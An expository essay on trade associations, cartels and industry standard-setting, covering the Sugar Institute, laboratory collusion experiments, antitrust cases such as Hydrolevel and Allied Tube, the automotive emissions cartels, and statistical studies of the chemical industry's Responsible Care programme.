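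It is also unclear why the flooring makers contributed to statistics that anyone could read. They may have been too large for Vives's result to apply, or may have gained something from the exchange besides better forecasts.

### Inside the Sugar Institute

In 1927, two years after the flooring decision, American cane sugar refiners met to set up their own association. Demand had fallen, they had far more capacity than they needed, and antitrust law now prevented the kind of merger that had consolidated the industry decades earlier. Their Sugar Institute operated from 1928 to 1936. Louis Place, a vice president of one refiner, wrote notes on the institute's meetings for about six colleagues. Genesove and Mullin used trial testimony and these notes, which cover January 1929 to July 1930. Place had strong opinions about how the institute should work, but he had little reason to disguise its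 purpose from his own firm.

The refiners' Code of Ethics required each of them to sell only at publicly announced prices and terms, and it standardised their contracts. The refiners never agreed on a price, a quota or market shares, and each could still cut its price, but only publicly. Within a year the Lerner index, which measures the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price, had doubled. The refiners raised prices by means of publicity, which was one of the features that set the flooring makers' exchange apart.

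To enforce the code, the institute conducted private investigations and audited refiners' stocks and the records of firms further down the supply chain. Members also reported their production and deliveries, and the staff sent back totals. A refiner could then calculate its market share and infer from a fall that someone was giving discounts. The largest refiners were the least willing to share sales figures, which were more sensitive, and members exchanged them for only a short time.

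False reports seem to have been rare. Genesove and Mullin found signs of them only in reports on undelivered contracts, even though the institute never audited the statistics. They suggest that a refiner who lied risked exposure by brokers, customers or its own purchases of raw sugar. Refiners needed about 107 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined sugar, so rivals could use those purchases to roughly check a refiner's output.

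In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) look more closely at the refiners' weekly meetings. Refiners used the meetings to interpret the rules, adapt them to new circumstances and decide whether a member had cheated. A refiner could also explain an unusual move before the others mistook it for cheating. Refiners still cheated often, but they were seldom punished. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which only the threat of a price war keeps a cartel together. Talking cost the refiners less than a price war and made them less likely to start one by mistake.

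The institute also had legitimate uses. Several refiners testified that the prospect of reliable statistics was an important reason they joined, and Place used the figures to judge his own firm's performance. Genesove and Mullin find collusion the most convincing explanation, but they do not rule out efficiency. The two motives could have worked together, because good statistics may have attracted refiners who would otherwise have stayed outside and profited from the higher price. A real benefit to members is therefore poor evidence that an association is harmless. After the Supreme Court ruled against the institute's main practices in 1936, the members dissolved it, although they could perhaps have kept its joint advertising and standard grades of sugar.

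### What ends cartels

The Sugar Institute left unusually good records and may not be typical. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of cartel studies. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and a few survived for decades. Cheating ended some cartels, but more often they ended because the high price attracted new competitors or because members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed.

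An association can help with the second problem by giving members a place to renegotiate. Levenstein and Suslow find many successful cartels in industries with low concentration, almost all of which relied on an industry association. Where the law restricts and monitors associations, cartels are much more likely to succeed in concentrated industries. This fits the view that a handful of firms can collude without an organisation, while a large group usually needs one.

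In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) studied recent international cartels and separated those that antitrust authorities ended from those that fell apart on their own. About a third had a plan for compensating members whose sales differed from their allocation, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, while those that relied on trade associations were less likely to.

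These comparisons do not establish causation. Retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel that is already failing, and firms that get on well enough to run an association might have kept a cartel together without the association.

More basically, researchers can study only the cartels they know about. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) reports that the US Justice Department prosecuted more than 500 price-fixing cartels between 1961 and 2013. Nobody knows how many it missed. An association could make a cartel easier to catch, because it keeps minutes and employs people who can testify, or harder to catch, because it gives competitors an innocent reason to meet. Records of known cartels may therefore overstate or understate the role of associations. They also don't show how many associations never fix prices, which one would need to know to judge how suspicious to be of an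 association.

Hoberg and Neretina (2023), in *Do Trade Associations Matter to Corporate Strategies?*, avoid part of this problem by starting with companies instead of cartels. Older and larger companies, and those with fewer opportunities to innovate, are the most likely to join associations. Hoberg and Neretina use directors' networks and geographic connections outside the industry to separate the effect of joining from these differences. They find that joining raises companies' profits and markups, but also makes them more efficient and better at managing risk. Markups can rise because of higher prices or lower costs, so the result is consistent with both traditions in the economics of associations.

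### Experiments in which competitors may talk

In a laboratory, researchers can decide which participants may talk to each other and can read everything the participants say. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, had students at the University of Exeter act as firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. Production cost nothing, and 300 simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 100. Firms set their prices simultaneously, shared the market if they tied for the lowest price, and then saw every firm's price.

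The students first played 29 rounds without communication. They then learned that they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, and played 24 more. There were six markets of each size. The average selling prices, leaving out the first five rounds, were:

| Firms in the market | Price without talk | Price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
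| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices were higher with talk in all 24 markets. Groups of four gained the most, about 75, compared with 43 for pairs and 54 for groups of eight. The peak at four is tentative because there were only six markets of each size, and the gains for six and eight firms did not differ significantly from the gain for two. Pairs had less to gain because they already kept prices fairly high without talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, studied markets where firms chose output and also found that pairs were better than larger groups at colluding without talking. This might explain why known cartels are not concentrated in industries with very few firms, since such firms may not need to take the legal risk of talking.

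When eight firms could talk, their price averaged 55, although in theory they should fail to collude whether they talk or not. From round 21 on, the game continued after each round with a probability of 5/6, so a player could expect six rounds, including the current one. A loyal member of an eight-firm cartel would earn an eighth of the market's profit in each, or 6/8 of one round's profit in total, while a cheat could take a whole round's profit immediately. An agreement to charge 100 lasted 3.6 rounds on average among eight firms, compared with 16 among four.

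The messages show how the students colluded. In 14 of the 24 markets, everyone charged 100 in the first round in which they could talk. In five markets, the firms took turns instead, with one charging 99 and the rest 100. In 19 cases, someone broke an agreement on 100 by charging 99, and in eight of these the price fell no further in the next round. One student who broke an agreement apologised and offered to let his rival undercut him next time.

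Persistent cheating was harder to deal with. One group of eight kept the price at 100 for twelve rounds before members began to undercut it. The others threatened to retaliate but backed down, and they could not agree on whether to punish the cheating. Two of them finally charged zero, but this did not restore the agreement, and the price averaged 38 for the remaining seven rounds.

#### After the talking stops

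Fonseca and Normann reversed the order for six more groups of four, letting them talk at first but not later. Their prices averaged 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 for groups of four that had not talked yet. Practice does not explain the difference between 67 and 6, because groups that never talked averaged 2.8 in the first half and 5.7 in the second. The effect varied a lot between groups, and prices drifted down after communication ended.

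If real markets behave similarly, stopping an association's meetings would not restore competition immediately. Courts would also set damages too low if they measured a cartel's overcharge against the price charged just after the cartel ended.

#### From students to associations

Unlike cartel records, the experiment can isolate the effect of talking and include groups that failed to collude. But the students played identical firms that faced no new competitors and no fines, and they earned about £14 each for an hour's work. Trade associations usually have other business to discuss, and their members risk prosecution if they discuss prices.

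*Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* reports an experiment that introduced sanctions and used machine learning to sort participants' messages by topic. Under sanctions, participants were less likely to discuss price fixing explicitly, and prices were lower when the discussion was less explicit. These results give some support to rules that keep prices off an association's agenda, even if members can still hint at them.

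Fonseca and Normann's design also excludes both ways that an association's data matter in theory. Demand never changed, so better information could not improve production, as it does in Kirby's model, and communication could not benefit buyers. Everyone saw every price after each round, so nobody needed an association's reports to detect cheating. Prices rose because the students could agree on a price and settle disputes. Competitors who meet regularly could do the same through an association that collects no data.

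## Court cases on standards defended as quality or safety rules

The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment could raise prices only by agreeing on them. A company in a real industry can also get a rival's product declared unsafe, and most customers can't check whether it is. Court records are good evidence of how this happens, because lawyers can obtain companies' letters and question witnesses under oath, but they don't reliably show how often it happens, since few people sue a standards committee that works properly.

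### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

A heating boiler can overheat or even explode if its water runs low, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a long-standing customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to a newer company, Hydrolevel.

Hydrolevel's device was a fixed probe with a time delay. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so its level can seem to drop below the probe for a moment when there is plenty left. To avoid false alarms, the device cut off the fuel only after a short delay.

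M&M responded through the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body with more than 90,000 members, whose boiler code 46 states had adopted. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the scheme worked like this:

1. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee on heating boilers. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer.
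2. M&M sent the letter to ASME under another executive's name, and ASME's staff routinely forwarded it to Hardin.
3. Hardin treated his reply as "unofficial", which allowed him to answer without consulting the subcommittee.
4. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on the society's stationery.
5. M&M instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

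Hardin warned in his reply that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. But the court of appeals pointed out that a probe placed high enough would still cut off the fuel in time.

Hydrolevel learned of the reply from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but its letter also "confirmed the intent" of the original reply and ended with a warning James had suggested. Customers remained wary, and after a newspaper article in 1974 ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. James's part in drafting the inquiry became public only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, but by the time of the trial it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

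Six of the nine justices ruled against ASME. Five of them agreed on a general rule that a standard-setting organisation is liable for officials who act with apparent authority, even if they act only for their own employers. Officials have apparent authority when outsiders reasonably take them to speak for the organisation. ASME argued that it should be liable only for conduct it had approved, but the majority thought this would encourage it to know as little as possible about what its officials did.

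M&M valued James's seat on the subcommittee. In a 1973 memo, one of its executives recommended keeping him on because of his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies", and cited a market share above 70% as proof of success. The memo shows that M&M had planned to use such positions against competitors. It doesn't establish that James's committee work won the market share, because the executive was making a case for him.

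The text of the code was not at fault, so an antitrust lawyer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries about the boiler code each year, and M&M needed a misleading answer to only one. The American Society of Civil Engineers' ethics article *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) accordingly stresses a balance of interests on committees and full disclosure by their members. If ASME's staff had known who wrote M&M's question, they would have had an obvious reason not to let the same man answer it.

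### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

Electrical wires in buildings often run through tubes called conduit, almost all of which was steel in 1980. Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. But there was a scientific basis for concern that burning plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise building.

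Indian Head needed its plastic conduit approved under the National Electrical Code, which is published by the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, and many insurers and inspectors reject products that fall outside it. An expert panel approved the conduit, which then needed the votes of a simple majority of the members at the association's annual meeting.

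The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes what followed. Allied, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife and employees of divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and none of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as planned, the other members favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164.

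The steel companies spent a little over $100,000 on this, or about $435 per recruit. The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which was tripled to $11.4 million. Applying the rule of reason, it found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but that it had subverted the process and could have expressed its opposition in a less restrictive way.

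The trial judge set the verdict aside because he considered the association "akin to a legislature" and therefore covered by the exemption for joint lobbying. In *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ordered him to reinstate the award. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had argued in their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* that the exemption does not cover private standard-setting. The Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two, noting that no government had given the association official authority and that some of its decision-makers stood to profit from restraining trade.

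Indian Head recovered only what it lost because the code itself put customers off, and nothing for sales it lost when governments turned the code into law. A company that captures a standards body may therefore still escape liability for some of the damage. The justices ruled only on the exemption, not on whether packing the meeting violated the Sherman Act.

The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987. The 1984 limit fits the original concern about high-rise fires. An honest debate in 1980 about the steel companies' real safety argument might have produced the same compromise, which would have delayed plastic conduit only where the danger was plausible.

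### Why safety did not justify the engineers' ban on bidding

James and Allied's recruits abused a procedure, but the National Society of Professional Engineers openly adopted a rule against price competition and defended it as a safety measure. The society's code of ethics barred members from giving a client any price information before the client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw.

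The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers. It argued that clients who chose the lowest bid would push engineers to skimp on testing and design, putting the public at risk. This resembles Akerlof's argument about used cars, because a client who cannot judge the quality of a design may pay too little for it. But the society's remedy withheld price information from clients without giving them better information about quality.

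In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the safety defence without deciding whether competitive bidding was dangerous. The trial court had made no findings on that question, and the justices held that it did not need to make any. The rule of reason does not allow a court to ask whether competition is good for the public in a particular industry, because Congress has already decided that it is. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can kill people if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would have negated most of the law.

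The reasoning was also partly economic, because the ban could prevent cheap and careless work only if it kept fees from falling. The society therefore admitted that the ban affected prices when it explained how the ban protected the public.

Better evidence of danger would not have saved the ban. That makes the ruling harsh, since it is at least possible that price competition makes some services less safe. However, the refusal is narrower than a rule that safety never matters. It leaves open the following:

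- **Individual decisions.** An engineer may refuse to quote a price until he understands a project, and a client may choose on reputation alone. Congress itself had told federal agencies to hire engineers in much the way the society preferred. None of this allows engineers to impose the same choice on every client.
- **Rules that help competition work.** The justices accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition. They specifically left the society free to seek approval for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.
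- **Ancillary safety restrictions.** They noted that courts had upheld limits on how a seller markets a product, if the limits had no anti-competitive effect and reasonably served its main purpose of protecting the public or itself from liability.
- **An exemption from Congress.** The argument that an industry works better without competition belongs there. Congress had already given partial exemptions to agricultural cooperatives, insurers and some newspapers, among others.

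A safety standard can also pass the ordinary test if it improves competition. Ten years later, in *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised that safety standards can significantly benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it. For example, a reliable fire rating lets a builder compare conduit from unfamiliar manufacturers.

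Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was unlawful but did not want to decide whether benefits other than competition could ever count in a rule's defense. He pointed out that minimum standards of competence for doctors may reduce the number of doctors and still be worth having, which is close to Leland's argument for a minimum standard. Even on that view, the engineers' rule went too far, because it kept clients from comparing prices after they had given every engineer complete information about the project, when an uninformed bid was no longer a danger.

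### Car makers and cleaner exhaust

Companies can also agree to keep a protective technology out of their products to save money. Suppose technology for cleaner exhaust costs each of two car makers €30 per car. If only one adopts it, that maker takes sales worth €50 per car from the other. Both therefore adopt it to avoid losing sales, neither gains any, and each is €30 per car worse off. Agreeing not to adopt it saves each maker that €30, but if cleaner air is worth €100 per car to the public, the agreement does far more harm than good.

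#### The American smog case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four main American car makers: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. They had worked together on air pollution since 1953 and had shared patents on pollution controls royalty-free since 1955. Such sharing can be lawful and useful because companies don't each have to solve the same problem, and the industry presented the programme as a way to speed up progress.

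The government's complaint alleged that the companies had also agreed to install pollution controls only on dates they all accepted. It claimed that in 1961 they delayed fitting a device to control crankcase fumes on cars sold outside California, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and some were willing to. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell Californian officials that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 model year. That June, California approved exhaust devices from independent suppliers, which triggered a state requirement for 1966 models. The car makers then found that they could meet the earlier date with their own technology.

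If these allegations are right, the agreement saved the car makers money and also kept information from regulators, who often learn what is feasible from the company that moves first. No car maker would move first, so California got the information from independent suppliers, who undermined the agreement much as a new entrant can undermine a price-fixing cartel.

The companies settled in 1969 without going to trial, admitting liability or paying a fine. The court order barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information and their joint statements to regulators. It also required them to license the shared patents to outsiders for free. New York City and other public bodies objected to the settlement, partly because a trial could have produced findings that supported their own damages claims. Some of the evidence became public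 in 1971, when a congressman placed a confidential Justice Department memorandum in the Congressional Record.

#### The European diesel case

The European Commission had stronger evidence when it decided a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had held regular technical meetings about diesel cars. These cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust further, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

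The Commission did not object to most of this cooperation. The companies could agree on a standard filler neck, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. A common filler neck lets any driver use any pump and does not limit how clean a car can be.

The carmakers' cooperation became unlawful when they coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks, the distance a car could travel between refills and their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 they assured one another that none of them would compete by cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. It treated this as a restriction of technical development, which Article 101 lists as an example of anticompetitive conduct. It also classified the conduct as a restriction by object, so it did not have to measure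 how much emissions had increased as a result.

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. All three companies acknowledged their involvement and settled, though BMW maintained that the talks had not affected its products. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never punished a cartel that concerned only technical development. It also gave the companies guidance on which parts of their cooperation were lawful.

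The companies' admissions and Daimler's account make the finding more secure than the American allegations. Still, the companies settled, so they did not fully contest the facts, and the size of the environmental harm remains unknown. The case was separate from Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests, and the cartel would have been illegal even if every car had met the legal limits.

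### Four acts in the name of safety

An industry can describe each of the following acts as "agreeing on a safety standard", but their effects and legal risks differ.

| Act | Example | Effect on competition | Likely treatment in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a floor for safety | Every boiler must have a low-water cutoff | Removes cheaper, less safe products, but firms can still compete to be safer | Usually the rule of reason |
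| Agreeing not to exceed the floor | No car maker will clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum | Stops firms from competing to be safer | High risk, with little room for a safety defence |
| Excluding those who fail the floor | A code omits plastic conduit | Can remove a dangerous product or a cheaper rival | Usually the rule of reason for a standards decision, while some boycotts are illegal per se |
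| Limiting output in the name of safety | Egg producers agree to keep fewer hens | Raises prices, even if every unit sold is safe | Illegal per se if it serves no joint project |

An agreement not to exceed a minimum standard is the hardest of the four to defend, because customers rarely benefit when competitors agree not to offer anything safer. Compatibility can be a reason for uniformity, as with the filler neck, but it seldom requires a limit on performance. An agreement can also act as a ceiling without stating one, for instance if members promise to adopt every improvement on the same day.

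How much a firm is harmed by being denied a label depends heavily on who requires it. A firm may manage without an optional label, but it may have no market left if insurers and building inspectors insist on one. Hydrolevel lost customers over a letter even though its author had called it unofficial.

A minimum standard is often hard to distinguish from a limit on output, because a safer product may require more space, labour or time, as the egg producers' larger cages did. A useful test is whether the rule would still achieve its stated aim if members could expand in other ways. Hens in larger cages are just as comfortable if the farmer builds a second henhouse, so welfare would not explain why an association also discouraged new henhouses, if it did.

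The test is less useful when the quantity itself causes the danger, as when competitors agree to limit their catch from a shrinking fish stock. They may have a sound reason for the limit, but they face the same argument that defeated the engineers. That argument may also apply to AI developers who want to slow down together.

### Whether antitrust law deters useful standards

Engineers and companies write standards partly because nobody else will. Writing for the three dissenting justices in *Hydrolevel*, Lewis Powell objected that an association may stop writing standards, or refuse to explain them, if one dishonest volunteer can expose it to triple damages. He thought ASME might stop answering questions about its codes, and the public would then have to learn about boiler safety through expensive trial and error or from a new bureaucracy.

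The figures give his view some support. The trial court ordered ASME to pay about $7.5 million, more than half its annual budget of just over $12 million. M&M and Hardin's employer, whose side stood to gain from the scheme, settled for $725,000 and $75,000 respectively. The court of appeals later found the award against ASME excessive and ordered a new calculation, but an association cannot count on such a ruling. Heidt (2010) similarly notes that American courts have been willing to attribute socially undesirable motives to standards organisations, even though Congress recognised the value of their work in a 2004 statute.

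However, ASME kept answering questions. In response to Hydrolevel's lawsuit, it began publishing its written interpretations and corrected some after review. The U.S. Supreme Court majority cited this as evidence that the association was best placed to prevent abuse. One association's response cannot show how many others abandoned a standard, and court records do not capture standards that were never written. But the change was inexpensive, and it made ASME's advice more reliable and harder to abuse.

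Most of the other protections are also fairly simple. An association can publish proposals before it votes on them, balance producers with users and independent experts, and make members with a stake in a decision step aside. It can also record its technical reasons and let excluded firms appeal to people who did not make the decision. Members can adopt these protections without giving up a useful safety standard, but enforcement is still necessary, because the fire protection association had a vote and an appeal, and Allied obeyed its rules. Pitofsky argued for firm enforcement in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* on the grounds that competitors can use self-regulation to disadvantage new rivals or new forms of competition.

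Voluntary adoption also reduces the risk, since a company that thinks a standard is wrong can ignore it and let customers decide. But voluntary adoption protects competition much less once a standard becomes influential. The boiler and electrical codes were both advisory, yet a product that failed either was at a serious disadvantage. An association therefore needs a more careful procedure if companies must in practice meet its standard to enter the market than if buyers can easily ignore its label.

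For most product standards, an open procedure and voluntary adoption should be enough, because a company can usually adopt a safer design even if its rivals do not. These safeguards are not enough if a precaution costs so much that any company adopting it alone would lose its customers to less careful rivals. Such companies may need a binding agreement, but under *Professional Engineers*, proof that competition had made their products dangerous would not justify limiting competition. They would have to ask Congress to exempt the agreement or, more simply, to require the precaution by law.

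## Statistical studies of standard-setting bodies and industry self-regulation

Researchers cannot tell from court records whether an industry's safety or environmental programme usually changes what companies do. They need to compare many companies, including some that did not join. The American chemical industry makes this comparison possible. Its main trade association started its programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, most chemical companies never joined, and federal law required both members and non-members to report toxic emissions and serious accidents.

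### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. According to industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to win back trust.

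The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made its members adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. For example, the codes required each company to keep reducing its waste but did not say by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress under what one of the association's board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody.

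King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and product. A company was more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, if it was large, focused on chemicals or had a name that business students recognised. This fits Olson's view that those with the most at stake will bear the cost of a collective effort.

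Companies whose plants were dirtier than similar plants elsewhere were also more likely to join. They had the most to gain from a label that made them look like everyone else, but perhaps also the most to learn from better-run competitors. King and Lenox concede that members may instead have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

### Effects on pollution

Members then improved their emissions, relative to those of similar plants, more slowly than other companies did. The gap was 0.045 a year on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. That is small for one year, but six years at that rate would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

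Members may have differed from other companies in ways the data don't capture. To remove any lasting differences, King and Lenox also examined changes within each company over time, including companies that joined or left after 1990. The gap was then 0.070 but no longer statistically significant, because few companies changed status. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.01, which is consistent with considerable harm but hardly any benefit. The corresponding estimate for individual plants is closer to zero.

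The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, non-members are a poor comparison group, because the programme affected them too.

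A similar problem arises if the programme headed off legislation. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argues that the association used voluntary action to discourage new regulations. Such regulations would have covered every chemical company, so comparing members with non-members cannot show the effect of avoiding them.

#### Separating the programme from its members

In an early working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that self-selection could bias the comparison in either direction. The programme may look worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution and want help, or better if companies that were about to clean up anyway join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrust a figure that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, each plant's output relative to the year before,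 because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report it as 0.8, 8 or 80.

They use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too. Nothing else about the Louisiana plant has changed, so a later difference in its emissions should come from the programme.

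This reasoning fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana, but that would make the programme look better than it is. More worryingly, a company under pressure in one state might move dirty production to another, and the programme would then appear to have caused pollution that it did not cause.

The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members. Emissions at all plants fell by about 4% a year, so membership would have offset nearly four years of reductions. The working paper found no average effect in most tests and, in a few, a 7–9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size. The estimated harm therefore depends heavily on the sample and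 method, and I would not put much weight on the 15.9% figure. The finding of no average benefit is much more reliable, since three sets of estimates agree on it.

### Effects on accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used data on 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. In a presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they report 304 such accidents in nearly 24,000 plant-years (one plant observed for one year). The result depends on what one compares members with:

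| Method | Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Comparison rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figures | 1.59 | 1.12 at non-members' plants | +0.47 |
| Matching members with similar non-members | 1.59 | about 2.25 implied without the programme | −0.66 |
| Instrumental variable | 1.32 predicted | 4.31 predicted without the programme | −2.99 |

The last row gives the study's main result, a 69% reduction in accidents. This implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had accidents at nearly four times the rate of other companies' plants. That is possible if the riskiest companies joined, but it is surprising because the estimate already allows for differences in size, industry and pollution. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Matching implies a reduction of about 29%, which seems more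 plausible, though matching cannot correct for unobserved differences.

The instrument for membership in Responsible Care is the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules forced companies to control these pollutants whether or not they joined, so the programme's pollution code added less to the costs of companies with a higher share. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the required equipment, such as incinerators for waste gases, does little to prevent accidents. Accident prevention depends more on machine guards and on noticing when pressure builds up. But if a company also made a plant safer while rebuilding it to meet the air rules, the estimated effect of Responsible Care would wrongly include the effect of regulation.

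They value the accidents avoided at $180 million to $800 million a year, based on an average property loss of $26 million. This is probably too high. The calculation treats all 1,037 plants that were ever in the programme as members every year, although on average they appear as members for fewer than eight of the years studied. The $26 million average may also be too high for some accidents, since one that kills a worker may damage very little property.

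#### Why safety improved and pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by each goal's costs and savings for a company. Preventing accidents reduces liability and insurance costs, and managers can achieve a lot just by paying attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign an annual report on safety, and chief executives of leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. Workers had their own reasons to cooperate. By contrast, cutting emissions often requires a company to redesign its production or buy treatment equipment, and because several of the chemicals were unregulated, the company might save nothing.

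On this account, the programme helped companies do what was already profitable, but it could not make them bear a cost for the industry's sake. Legal backing would then matter even if no court enforced the association's code, because liability for accidents gives companies a reason to follow it. The explanation is attractive, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran did not measure each plant's liability. Comparing plants with different liability or insurance costs would test it better. The two results also rest on different instruments, which could explain part of the contrast.

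Companies may have had reason to stay in the programme even if it didn't reduce pollution. Barnett and King find in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen, who run out of fish if they don't restrain themselves, whatever the public thinks. A chemical industry worried about its reputation can try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

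### Expulsion and outside checks

Some associations were much stricter. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* compares Responsible Care, the chemical manufacturers' programme, with that of the National Association of Chemical Distributors. The distributors' association suspended several companies for missing a deadline in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing an outside review of their written policies, and it later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. At the manufacturers' association, outside reviews were optional, and only about half the members had had one by mid-2000. Some manufacturers reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

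An association that depends on fees is usually reluctant to lose members. The distributors' association could be strict because its members' suppliers wanted it to be. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and the manufacturers' contracts allowed this, so a distributor with several suppliers faced several different audits. A single outside audit was more convenient, and a distributor that quit the association to avoid it would still have had to satisfy its suppliers.

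This fits a study of 16 medium-sized chemical companies that Nash describes. All 16 had begun auditing their carriers' safety, but inside their own plants the programme's effects ranged from almost nothing to what some managers called a "whole new way of thinking". Companies seem to have enforced the code more readily against their trading partners than against themselves. Nash had no data on whether the distributors' stricter programme reduced accidents or pollution.

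Strictness also appears to affect which companies join. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade-association programmes and linked a credible threat of expulsion to cleaner membership. However, the study covered only four programmes, which were in different industries and differed in more than their use of expulsion. A programme may also attract clean companies without reducing their pollution.

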